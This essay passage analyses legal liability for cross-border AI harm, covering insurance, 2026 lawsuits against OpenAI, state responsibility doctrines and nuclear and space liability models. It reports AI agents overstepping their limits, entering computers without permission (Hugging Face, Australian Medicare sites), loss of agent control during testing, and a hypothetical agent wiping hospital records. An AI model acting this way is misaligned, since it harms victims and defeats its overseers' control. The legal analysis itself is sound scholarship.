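Insurance can compensate victims when the liable company can't pay, and insurers can demand safer practices before they sell coverage. Tran reports that major insurers are testing policies for losses caused by chatbots' mistakes. Such losses suit insurance because it is fairly easy to identify the victim and measure the harm. It is harder to insure against the failure of a model that thousands of hospitals and banks share, because all the claims would arrive at once.

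An attack of unknown origin can also complicate insurance claims. After the NotPetya worm, the drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, some of which refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. The Lloyd's insurance market in London now requires dedicated cyber policies to exclude serious state-backed attacks. If nobody knew whether an AI agent was working for a government, an insurer could delay payment while it investigated. Policies for AI incidents should therefore specify who pays in the meantime.

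If the defendant is uninsured, the claimants must find its assets. A judgment from D's courts is enough to seize money that the developer has in D. To reach money in A, the claimants must ask A's courts to recognise the judgment. Recognition is easy between EU countries. In the United States, it is governed by state law, and judges can refuse it if the foreign court had no proper basis for hearing the case.

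The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, a treaty on the subject, might not help. For claims between strangers, it covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only where the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. The hospitals' lost data may not count as tangible property, and a developer would say that it acted only in A. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

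Suing in D is more convenient for the claimants, but a judgment from A's courts is much easier to collect. If the developer has little money in D, the claimants should probably sue in A from the start.

### Claims arising from the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, has not sued. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources. No foreign victim of the year's breaches appears to have sued for compensation either.

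LASST is trying to fill the gap with its lawsuit. It seeks no damages, only court orders, including one that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly causing its agents to enter computers without permission. The proposed order does not mention where those computers are, so it could protect a hospital in D as well as a company in California. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST was not a victim of the attack, so it must show some loss of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. OpenAI may argue that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's normal work.

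California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights or safety. He does not need to show a loss to bring these claims. According to IBTimes UK, he alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he cites the Australian government websites among other targets. The figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

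The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is less than OpenAI was spending each day on reviewing its records. A court could count many more violations, for instance by treating misleading statements to consumers separately. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take any profits from risky ones, which could cost more than the penalties. None of that money would automatically go to anyone in Australia.

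In a broader case, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November, asking a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI. Their central argument is that the companies have no realistic way to stop the catastrophes that their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Judges will probably hesitate to halt an industry over harm that hasn't happened. A claim over damage that a single AI agent caused to a hospital would be a much better test of the law.

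### Would strict liability make AI safer?

Supporters of strict liability point out that negligence law lets a company ignore the risk that remains after it takes reasonable precautions. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests a year, each with a 0.01% chance of causing $50 million in damage despite those precautions. The expected damage is $5 million a year. Under negligence law, the developer pays none of it. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for any damage, so it would have to consider whether all 1,000 tests were worth $5 million and whether further precautions might cost less.

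Strict liability also spares victims from proving what went wrong inside a foreign company, and it would give developers a reason to care about people abroad whom their own government might ignore. Some legal scholars would treat work on the most dangerous models like blasting with explosives, for which US courts already impose strict liability. Unlike product liability, that would cover unreleased models.

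Opponents reply that the threat of liability does little to deter the largest accidents. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so it has little more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion accident than a $50 billion one. Strict liability might also make developers pay for their customers' carelessness, discourage small companies and useful open models, and give hospitals less reason to secure their own networks. Courts can address part of this by awarding lower damages to careless victims.

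The evidence that strict liability makes products safer is thin. In 2010 the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines and found little sign that product liability had reduced accidents. They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already push companies to make widely sold products safe. That is a good reason to doubt that strict liability makes ordinary consumer products safer, but it applies less to the hospitals in D, which were never the developer's customers and so could not take their business elsewhere. Regulation of AI agents is also still weak.

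A more serious problem is that strict liability would tempt companies to hide breaches, because they would have to pay for every one they revealed. Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not written to it. Strict liability for harm to outsiders would therefore probably improve safety only if companies also had a legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment larger than the damages they could avoid by it.

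## When is a state responsible for a private company's AI?

If the companies can't pay, or no court will hear the claims against them, country D may turn to the governments of A, B and C. D would have to show that at least one of those governments itself broke international law, which a government can do by failing to act.

### Attribution and breach

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). A state is responsible when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. These obligations come from treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. The articles set no general requirement of intent, so D would not face the obstacle that hacking laws create for the hospitals.

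The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly commended them to governments without deciding whether to adopt them. But a government would struggle to dismiss them as mere proposals. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts and other bodies had referred to the articles or their commentaries.

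### Why a developer's agent is not normally the state's

A state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and for bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. It isn't responsible for a company merely because the company is registered or taxed on its territory, and normally not even if it owns the company. Space is an exception, because a treaty makes states responsible for private activity there.

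A private company's conduct is attributable to a state if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák argues that these are three separate standards, so any one of them would be enough. If A's intelligence service told the developer to attack D's hospitals, A would be responsible for the attack as if its own officers had carried it out.

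Control is harder to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute all their abuses to the United States. That would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A government that regulates a developer has much less control than that. The US government could order Fable 5 offline, but that power does not mean it directs what the model does.

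A state can also become responsible afterwards by adopting private conduct as its own. Iran did so after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Speaking up for a national company after an incident would not normally count as adopting its conduct.

The legal consequences of the same malfunction can depend on who runs the agent. If a ministry's agent exceeds its task and wipes foreign records, the state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that nobody authorised the deletion. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that states should be responsible for the foreseeable effects of AI cyber tools that they deploy without adequate testing or supervision. If a contractor runs the agent on the state's lawful instructions but carries them out unlawfully, the state is generally not responsible unless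 it had effective control of the operation.

### The duty to prevent harm

D could instead accuse a government of failing to prevent the harm. The attack would still be a private company's act, and the government would be responsible only for its own failure to regulate or intervene. Three cases developed this idea.

In the first half of the 20th century, a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and forests in the US state of Washington. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal also let the smelter keep running but required it to cut emissions when weather conditions made them dangerous.

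The *Corfu Channel* case extended the idea beyond pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. So if C knew that the attack was coming from its territory and did nothing, D might have a claim against C even without knowing who launched the agent.

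*Pulp Mills*, decided in 2010, concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. This duty includes passing rules, enforcing them and supervising private operators. Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to notify Argentina before authorising the mills, but Argentina did not prove harmful pollution. The court held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, and the one mill that had been built kept operating.

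In July 2025 the ICJ applied similar reasoning to climate change. It advised that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' greenhouse gas emissions, even though the emissions are not attributable to the state. D could make the same argument about A's failure to regulate AI developers.

### What due diligence requires

Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable steps, so harm alone does not prove a breach. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a separate set of articles, gives the fullest account of the duty.

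A government is responsible only if it knew about the risk or was in a position to know, so harm that nobody could have foreseen doesn't count. The commission judges this by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government can't avoid responsibility by not looking. It must keep checking for dangerous activities, including ones that seemed safe when they began. The risk can be a low probability of disaster or a high probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous.

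How much a government must do also depends on its capacity. A poor country can be held to a lower standard, but it still has a duty. A country with several frontier developers and a well-funded cyber agency has to do more than one that hosts a single small data centre.

The steps normally include laws, inspections and enforcement. The commission uses accepted international standards as a reference point for judging whether they are adequate. It also mentions a 1986 fire at a warehouse of the Swiss chemical company Sandoz, which sent toxic chemicals into the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

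Finally, Article 17 of the prevention articles requires a government to notify any state likely to be affected by an emergency, without delay and by the fastest means available, and to share the relevant information. A warning can help even when the government cannot stop the harm, because hospitals that hear of an attack in time can disconnect their systems.

### The dispute over digital harm

The prevention articles cover only activities that could cause significant harm through their "physical consequences". The International Law Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and social policy because including it would have made the subject unmanageable. The harm must come from the physical nature of the activity, as when a reservoir bursts or stored explosives go off.

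This fits AI badly. A fire at a data centre on the border would qualify, but an agent's commands probably would not. The patient who died in D suffered physical harm, but it resulted from software instructions and lost records, not from any physical property of the machines in C. The hospitals' wiped files are even further from what the commission had in mind. The prevention articles are not a treaty either, and the United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

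D would do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, which has no such limit, but states disagree about whether its rule binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included a version of the rule in a list of voluntary norms. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and Japan regard due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation. The United States, Britain and Israel have said that states have not established such an obligation. The American position matters most for AI because so many frontier developers are based in the United States.

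Experts also disagree about how much the duty would require. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of international law and cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a state must act against a serious operation from its territory once it knows of the operation. They did not think the state must monitor networks or take precautions against future attacks. That distinction works poorly for AI agents, because a duty to stop an agent is of little use if no one has built a way to stop it.

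Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an essay from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, rightly says only that states "arguably" must take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. It concludes that this covers malfunctions as well as misuse. In *International Law for a Fragile World*, the legal scholar Sergey Sayapin goes further and proposes changing the law to make due diligence a continuous duty to anticipate risks, with mandatory assessments of high-impact AI systems. He acknowledges that state practice in cyberspace is uneven.

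### The argument from the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. International law includes the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when damage could be serious or irreversible.
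2. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
3. Human rights bodies have applied precaution to this duty, so a threat need not be certain or imminent.
4. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, but the possibility is credible enough to require action now.

The second step has good support. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, including through licensing, supervision and practical safety measures. Companies have no direct duties under human rights law, but a government must still control the dangers they create.

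The first step is weaker. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues cite more recent support from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, but it concerned the marine environment. They also want developers to have to prove their products are safe before selling them, but the ICJ declined to shift the burden of proof that way in *Pulp Mills*.

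Opponents of the third step can cite a European test under which a state must act if it knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. Druzin and colleagues reply that this test was developed for police protection of threatened individuals, and that courts have been less strict about dangerous activities. They are right, but another of their examples, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), is less helpful than it looks. The UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders who had complained.

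Another objection is that regulation would give up sure benefits to avoid a speculative danger. In reply, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But the most influential version of the principle calls only for "cost-effective" measures, so a state could reasonably argue that testing and incident reporting satisfy it and that halting development would not be cost-effective.

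People in D would face a further obstacle, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that a state can also be responsible when serious environmental harm from its territory reaches people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it rejected climate change claims by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries. The United States is not bound by either court's treaty, and it has long denied that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights applies outside its territory.

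Druzin and colleagues largely avoid this problem because extinction would also kill people at home, but it remains for an agent that harms only people abroad. They make a reasonable case that governments must assess catastrophic AI risks and have some system for regulating them. Their argument does not establish a duty to adopt any particular measure, and they leave the form of regulation open.

### Could a missing kill switch breach the duty?

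No treaty expressly requires states to make AI developers install kill switches, and there is no accepted international standard for them. Binding duties about stopping AI systems are rare in the instruments that Perez surveyed. Due diligence also leaves states some choice in how to meet it, so a government that required strict testing and close monitoring could argue that it had acted reasonably without a kill-switch law.

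A government with no legal means of stopping a dangerous system would be in a worse position. In 1862 a private shipyard on the Mersey built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. US diplomats warned Britain, but the government ordered the ship detained only after it had sailed, and it captured or sank more than 60 vessels. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal rejected Britain's excuse that its laws had given it too little power to act. Britain paid $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

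Britain and the United States had agreed in advance on the rules for that case, which concerned a neutral country's duties in wartime, but they disagreed about what due diligence meant. Britain proposed the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted care in proportion to the danger and to the power of the state. The International Law Commission notes that the tribunal seemed to favour the American definition. A court that applied this definition to AI would demand the most care from the countries with the most powerful developers, including the United States.

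If a court followed the *Alabama* ruling and treated the lack of a law as a failure in itself, a government would gain little by rejecting the AI Kill Switch Act to avoid responsibility. Officials might otherwise prefer not to have clear power to stop a system, because the government would have fewer excuses for failing to use it.

A's lack of a kill-switch law would still not give D a claim by itself. A state breaches a duty to prevent harm only when the harm occurs, although before then it can breach a separate duty to notify or assess risks. As in a claim against the developer, D would also have to show that a switch would have helped. If nobody had noticed the agent, D would do better to argue that A should have required monitoring.

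### What governments could foresee after 2026

After the incidents of 2026, governments would find it as hard as companies to claim that they could not have foreseen such harm. Just Security warns that state responsibility usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and that AI agents may behave unpredictably. But the general danger is now well known, and legislators in Washington have proposed several laws in response.

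The incidents therefore strengthen the argument that governments must regulate the testing and use of agents. They don't show that a government knew about any particular attack, which D would need to prove under *Corfu Channel*. They are also weak evidence that a catastrophe is foreseeable, since none came close to one. A government that permits the release of dangerous model weights should expect the closest scrutiny of what it knew beforehand, because it can't recall the copies.

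### Applying the rules to A, B and C

None of the three governments told anyone to attack the hospitals, controlled the operation or adopted it afterwards. The attack is therefore not attributable to any of them, and D must show that at least one failed to take reasonable steps.

| Country | Possible failure | Main difficulty for D |
|---|---|---|
| A, home of the developer | Allowing unsafe agents into use, or not ordering the developer to cut the agent off | A may have had reasonable rules and no warning of this attack |
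| B, home of the customer | Not making the customer revoke the agent's credentials after a warning | Few governments supervise how ordinary firms maintain networks |
| C, location of the machines | Leaving the machines running after a warning | C may have known nothing until D called |

D's case against C could become the strongest once D has warned C, because the machines are on C's territory. A, by contrast, is better placed to reduce the risk before an attack, through its rules for developers. Each government is responsible for its own failure, even if another also failed.

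Suppose the agent wipes a hospital's records at 8 a.m., 9 a.m., 11 a.m. and 6 p.m., and each loss costs $7.5 million. D warns C at 10 a.m. with good evidence, and C could reasonably get the machines turned off by 1 p.m., but its officials do nothing until the next day. C's failure to act caused only the 6 p.m. loss, so even if D proves everything, it can claim only $7.5 million of the $30 million total from C. If C's law gave its officials no power to act, D could cite the *Alabama* ruling.

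A finding that C had breached its duty would also help D justify a countermeasure, such as disabling the agent itself.

### The Medicare breach

Australia would have a weak claim against the United States over the Medicare breach. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no public evidence that US officials directed its agent or knew about the breach while it was happening. The harm was minor, and data on a website does not meet the prevention articles' requirement of physical consequences.

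Australia and the United States also hold different legal views. Australia said in 2017 that a state should take reasonable steps to end harmful cyber activity from its territory if it knows of an internationally wrongful act and can stop it. The United States does not accept a general legal duty of this kind. Even on Australia's view, the knowledge condition would be hard to meet. A company's mistake is also probably not an "internationally wrongful act", since that term normally refers to conduct by states.

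Australia's best argument would be that the United States should have regulated such agents already. An executive order had recognised the risks of AI agents about two weeks before the breach. But that was too little time to write and enforce new rules, and it is unclear whether any likely rule would have caught this agent in time.

OpenAI waited 29 days before writing to Australia, but it had no duty under international law to notify Australia, and the US government could not pass on what it did not know. A law requiring developers to report to their own government would give it that information. If the US government then kept a serious breach secret from the country affected, its position would be more like Albania's.

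The United States would find it harder to defend its conduct if a similar breach happened in 2027. It has now had clear warning of the risk, and the Fable 5 order showed that it can act against a developer within hours.

### Remedies and obstacles

A responsible state must end a continuing breach and make reparation. Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. D might ask C to turn off the machines, preserve the logs and pay for the damage its delay caused.

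Proof would be difficult because most of the evidence is in other countries. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the waters where the mines lay. But the court refused to presume from that control alone that Albania knew about the mines. It also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission. D would risk a similar ruling if it broke into C's machines to collect evidence.

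A state can prove a breach and still receive no compensation if it can't show that the breach caused the harm. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation. Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done what the law required. D would face the same difficulty if the agent could have kept running from another country after C turned off its machines.

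D may never get a hearing, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. Consent can come through a treaty, a general declaration or an agreement about one case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The *Trail Smelter* and *Alabama* tribunals existed only because the governments had agreed to arbitrate. The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI without the consent of A or C. The opinion might clarify the law, but it would not bind A or C or entitle D to compensation.

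A powerful state may ignore a judgment it dislikes. When the ICJ ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States rejected the decision and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991 after a change of government. D might not bring a case against A if D's hospitals and banks depend on models that A can order offline.

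## Would nuclear and space liability rules work for AI?

Under the ordinary rules, the hospitals in country D usually have to prove that a company was careless to get compensation, and D itself has to prove that a government failed in its duty to prevent harm. Treaties on nuclear power and spacecraft remove that burden. After a nuclear accident, the plant's operator must pay even if it did nothing wrong. If a satellite falls on another country, the state that launched it must pay, and so must a state whose territory a private company launched it from.

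Governments could agree on similar rules for AI, but they would first have to decide who takes the place of the plant operator or the launching state.

### How nuclear liability works

Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants in the 1950s because one accident could cost more than they were worth. The US Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited their liability and helped to insure it. Western European governments agreed on the Paris Convention in 1960, and the *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963) set out similar rules for countries elsewhere. The two conventions have five main rules in common:

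1. Only the plant's operator is liable. Victims cannot sue the company that built the reactor, even if the design was bad.
2. Victims do not have to prove fault, only that the accident caused their loss.
3. The operator's liability can have an upper limit, and victims must claim within a fixed period. Tran notes that under the Paris Convention this is generally ten years for property damage, and that many members now allow thirty for personal injury.
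4. The operator must have insurance or other funds to cover its liability.
5. The courts of one country hear all the claims, normally the country where the accident happened. Other member states must enforce their judgments.

These rules work best together, because an insurer can more easily cover one company up to a known sum than dozens of suppliers without a limit. But they can protect a supplier that was at fault. Japan's national law also shields suppliers, and in 2016 a Tokyo court dismissed a claim by thousands of people against the companies that built the Fukushima reactors.

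The current limits vary widely. Tran reports that under the Paris Convention and its supplementary treaty, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the state where the plant is located and €300 million from the member states together. The Vienna Convention, as amended in 1997, requires at least 300 million special drawing rights, a unit of account based on several major currencies. Nuclear Engineering International put this at about $400 million, of which the state may supply up to half.

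The United States has much more money available for nuclear accidents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers cover about the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry would collectively pay about the next $13 billion. The government backs any further loss, although Congress would have to decide how much to pay.

### What Chernobyl exposed

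In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material spread across Europe. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear liability convention. It paid no compensation abroad, and no state brought a formal claim against it. Governments such as West Germany's compensated their own farmers instead.

Soviet membership would not have solved the problem, because the Paris and Vienna systems were separate and the liability limits were far too low. An accident in a country that belonged to one system gave no rights to victims in a country that belonged to the other. The Vienna Convention let a state limit liability to $5 million at the 1963 price of gold, worth about $50 million by 1986. Belarus later estimated its own losses over 30 years at $235 billion.

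A 1988 protocol linked the two systems. In 1997 governments raised the Vienna limits and widened the definition of damage to include costs such as restoring the environment. They also adopted the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, which adds an international fund to the money the plant's own state must make available.

Many countries have not joined the newer treaties. Vasquez Maignan (2024), in *Nuclear Liability*, counts 34 states in the protocol linking the Paris and Vienna systems, but only 16 in the 1997 amendment to the Vienna Convention. China remains outside both systems. Even the €1.5 billion available under the Paris system would cover less than 1% of Belarus's estimate of its losses from Chernobyl.

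### State liability for satellites

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what private companies do in space and makes launching states liable for damage. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that this liability does not expressly require fault, or even a wrongful act. A country hit by a satellite therefore doesn't have to show that any government broke the law.

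The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) defines a launching state as one that launches an object, arranges for someone else to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If several states qualify, each is liable for the full amount, and they divide the cost among themselves. Compensation for damage on the ground has no upper limit.

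The victims' government normally has a year to claim after the damage occurs or after it identifies the launching state. Neither the government nor the victims have to try the local courts first. If the two governments haven't settled within a year of the claim, either can ask for a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if both have agreed to be bound.

Canada used the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit on 24 January 1978. Radioactive debris landed across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada and took months to answer its questions. The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost nearly C$14 million.

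Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, this covered only the extra cost of the operation, not the staff and equipment Canada would have paid for anyway. Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. In the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost. It did not expressly accept liability.

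Canada still did much better than the foreign victims of Chernobyl. It recovered money from a superpower without having to prove negligence, although it took more than three years and Canada could not compel full payment.

### Compensation funds

A whole industry can also pay into a fund for victims. When a tanker spills oil, its owner is liable up to a limit without proof of fault, and an international fund pays further compensation up to a higher limit. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into the fund according to how much they receive, whichever ship caused the spill. The fund can still run short. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, it initially paid only 15% of each accepted claim.

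During the Covid-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing programme COVAX set up a scheme to compensate people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects. Claimants did not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault. Tran considers such schemes useful where courts and insurance markets are weak, and notes that they covered people even in conflict zones.

| Regime | Who pays | Proof of fault | Upper limit | Main difficulty for AI |
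|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conventions | The plant's operator, then governments | No | Usually | Several companies share control of an AI system |
| Space convention | Every launching state | No, for damage on the ground | None | An AI system has no obvious launching state |
| Oil pollution funds | The shipowner, then companies that receive oil | No | Yes | Governments would need a fair basis for contributions |
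| COVAX vaccine scheme | A fund that donors support | No | A formula sets each payment | The public might end up paying for private companies' accidents |

A fund for AI accidents could charge developers according to the computing power they use. It could pay the hospitals before anyone had traced the agent, which neither the nuclear nor the space rules would do. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount of computing power. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes this criticism of the US oil spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax per barrel. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

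### Tran's comparison and Trout's proposal

Tran compares nuclear liability, vaccine schemes and the International Monetary Fund's role in financial crises as models for handling cross-border AI harm. Tran argues that the right model depends on how complex the harm is and how quickly it develops. Private insurance may be enough for a chatbot's error, but a sudden failure of critical infrastructure would need governments to act together, as they do in a financial crisis.

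Tran expects an effective system to combine strict liability, shared funds and a clearly responsible party, but proposes no specific design because the political obstacles are so large. Tran is also wary of using public money because companies develop AI mainly for profit, whereas vaccines and financial stability benefit almost everyone. If governments covered AI companies' losses, taxpayers could pay for accidents while shareholders kept the gains.

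Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a more definite plan based on nuclear insurance. The developer of a frontier model would be solely liable, up to a limit and without proof of fault, for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. A law might define such events by the amount of damage, the type of failure or what the system affected, such as critical infrastructure. Developers would have to insure themselves against this liability.

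Trout argues that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Compulsory insurance would make them pay an annual premium based on an insurer's estimate of the danger rather than their own. Nuclear insurance also helps to enforce safety standards. American nuclear companies insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which requires its members to join an industry safety body. That body once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the utility's board and the nuclear regulator its warnings that the utility had ignored.

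In the 2025 article, Trout limits compulsory insurance to a few leading developers and specific catastrophic risks. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more, and could not buy it from an insurer it owned. Insurers indicated to Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much beyond $500 million, so governments would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer or force insurers to cover them jointly.

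Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though the company did not fund the 2025 article.

### Who would replace the plant operator?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve centralised control, clear physical limits and distinct disasters. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that its comparison is with power plants. This only partly answers the criticism, because a power plant also stays in one place under one licensed operator, and a serious accident there is easy to notice.

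The nuclear rule doesn't directly support Trout's choice of the developer either. An AI developer resembles the company that builds a reactor, and the customer who uses the model resembles the plant's operator. Copying the rule literally would make the customer in B solely liable to the hospitals and protect the developer in A. That would be a poor result, because the customer may be a small firm that knows little about how the model works.

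But a developer that hosts its model also runs it, much as an operator runs a nuclear plant. Trout cites research suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous. For hosted frontier models, the developer therefore seems the better party to hold liable. A treaty could require the developer to compensate victims first, then let it recover money from a grossly careless customer.

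Tran fears that choosing a single party to hold liable may be almost impossible, because many companies contribute to an AI product and the small ones could not bear the cost. This is a serious problem for AI products in general but less so for frontier models, where three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

The hospitals' $30 million loss might be too small to count as a critical occurrence, unless the law covered any attack on critical infrastructure. The treaty would also have to count lost data as damage and define where an AI accident happens. If it chose the place where the agent runs, the hospitals would have to sue in C. Letting them sue in D and requiring A to enforce the judgment would be better, because it would remove much of the difficulty of collecting the money.

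### Which state would replace the launching state?

The space rules could make the governments of A, B and C liable for the attack on the hospitals, because the developer in A released the model, the customer in B arranged for the agent to run, and the agent operated from C's territory. D could claim the full $30 million from any one of them and leave the three to divide the cost.

That would be generous to D but harsh on C, whose only connection is a data centre. It makes more sense to put the main liability on A, which can regulate the developer before anything goes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* considers a similar question, whether the software developer's home state could be responsible for AI used in space. For AI on the ground, the treaty could name the state where the developer had its headquarters when it released the model, so that the company couldn't shift liability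 to another state by moving afterwards.

A's taxpayers would not necessarily bear the whole cost. The United States requires private launch companies to carry up to $500 million in insurance against claims by third parties. It could require the same of AI developers.

Under such a treaty, Australia would not have needed to show that US officials did anything wrong before the Medicare breach. It would still have had to argue, as Canada did, that cleanup costs counted as damage.

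Tracing the source would be harder for D than it was for Canada. States register their satellites, and one fragment of Cosmos 954 had Cyrillic lettering on it. An AI agent may leave no clue as obvious, and D can't claim from a launching state it can't identify.

### Could anyone price the risk?

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk (2026)* adapts traditional criteria for deciding whether insurers can cover a risk. These criteria include random losses, a bounded maximum loss and a premium that both the insurer and the customer can accept. Catastrophic AI accidents fit them badly. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion. If its chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $10 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 50, it is $200 million. Nobody has enough accident records to choose between those figures.

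Trout finds grounds for optimism in insurers' experience with cyberattacks. In 2017 the WannaCry worm cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet claims on cyber insurance came to only 32% of premiums that year. Insurers that had never considered their exposure to a pandemic fared much worse with Covid-19. Trout concludes that insurers can price even a very uncertain danger if they recognise it, but fail badly with dangers they have overlooked.

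The cyber figures are less reassuring than they look. The 32% omits much of the NotPetya loss, including Merck's claim, because it fell on property insurance. Cyber policies also exclude many catastrophes, whereas Trout's plan would forbid insurers to exclude the ones that matter most.

### Stolen and published weights

Under the Vienna Convention, a nuclear operator can remain liable for stolen nuclear material for up to 20 years after the theft. A similar rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to guard their private weights, and victims could claim from the developer even if nobody caught the thief.

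Deliberately published weights are a harder case. If a developer were liable for everything strangers did with their copies, it probably could not buy insurance, because it cannot control those copies. But if the law exempted published models, a developer could escape the insurance requirement by publishing its weights.

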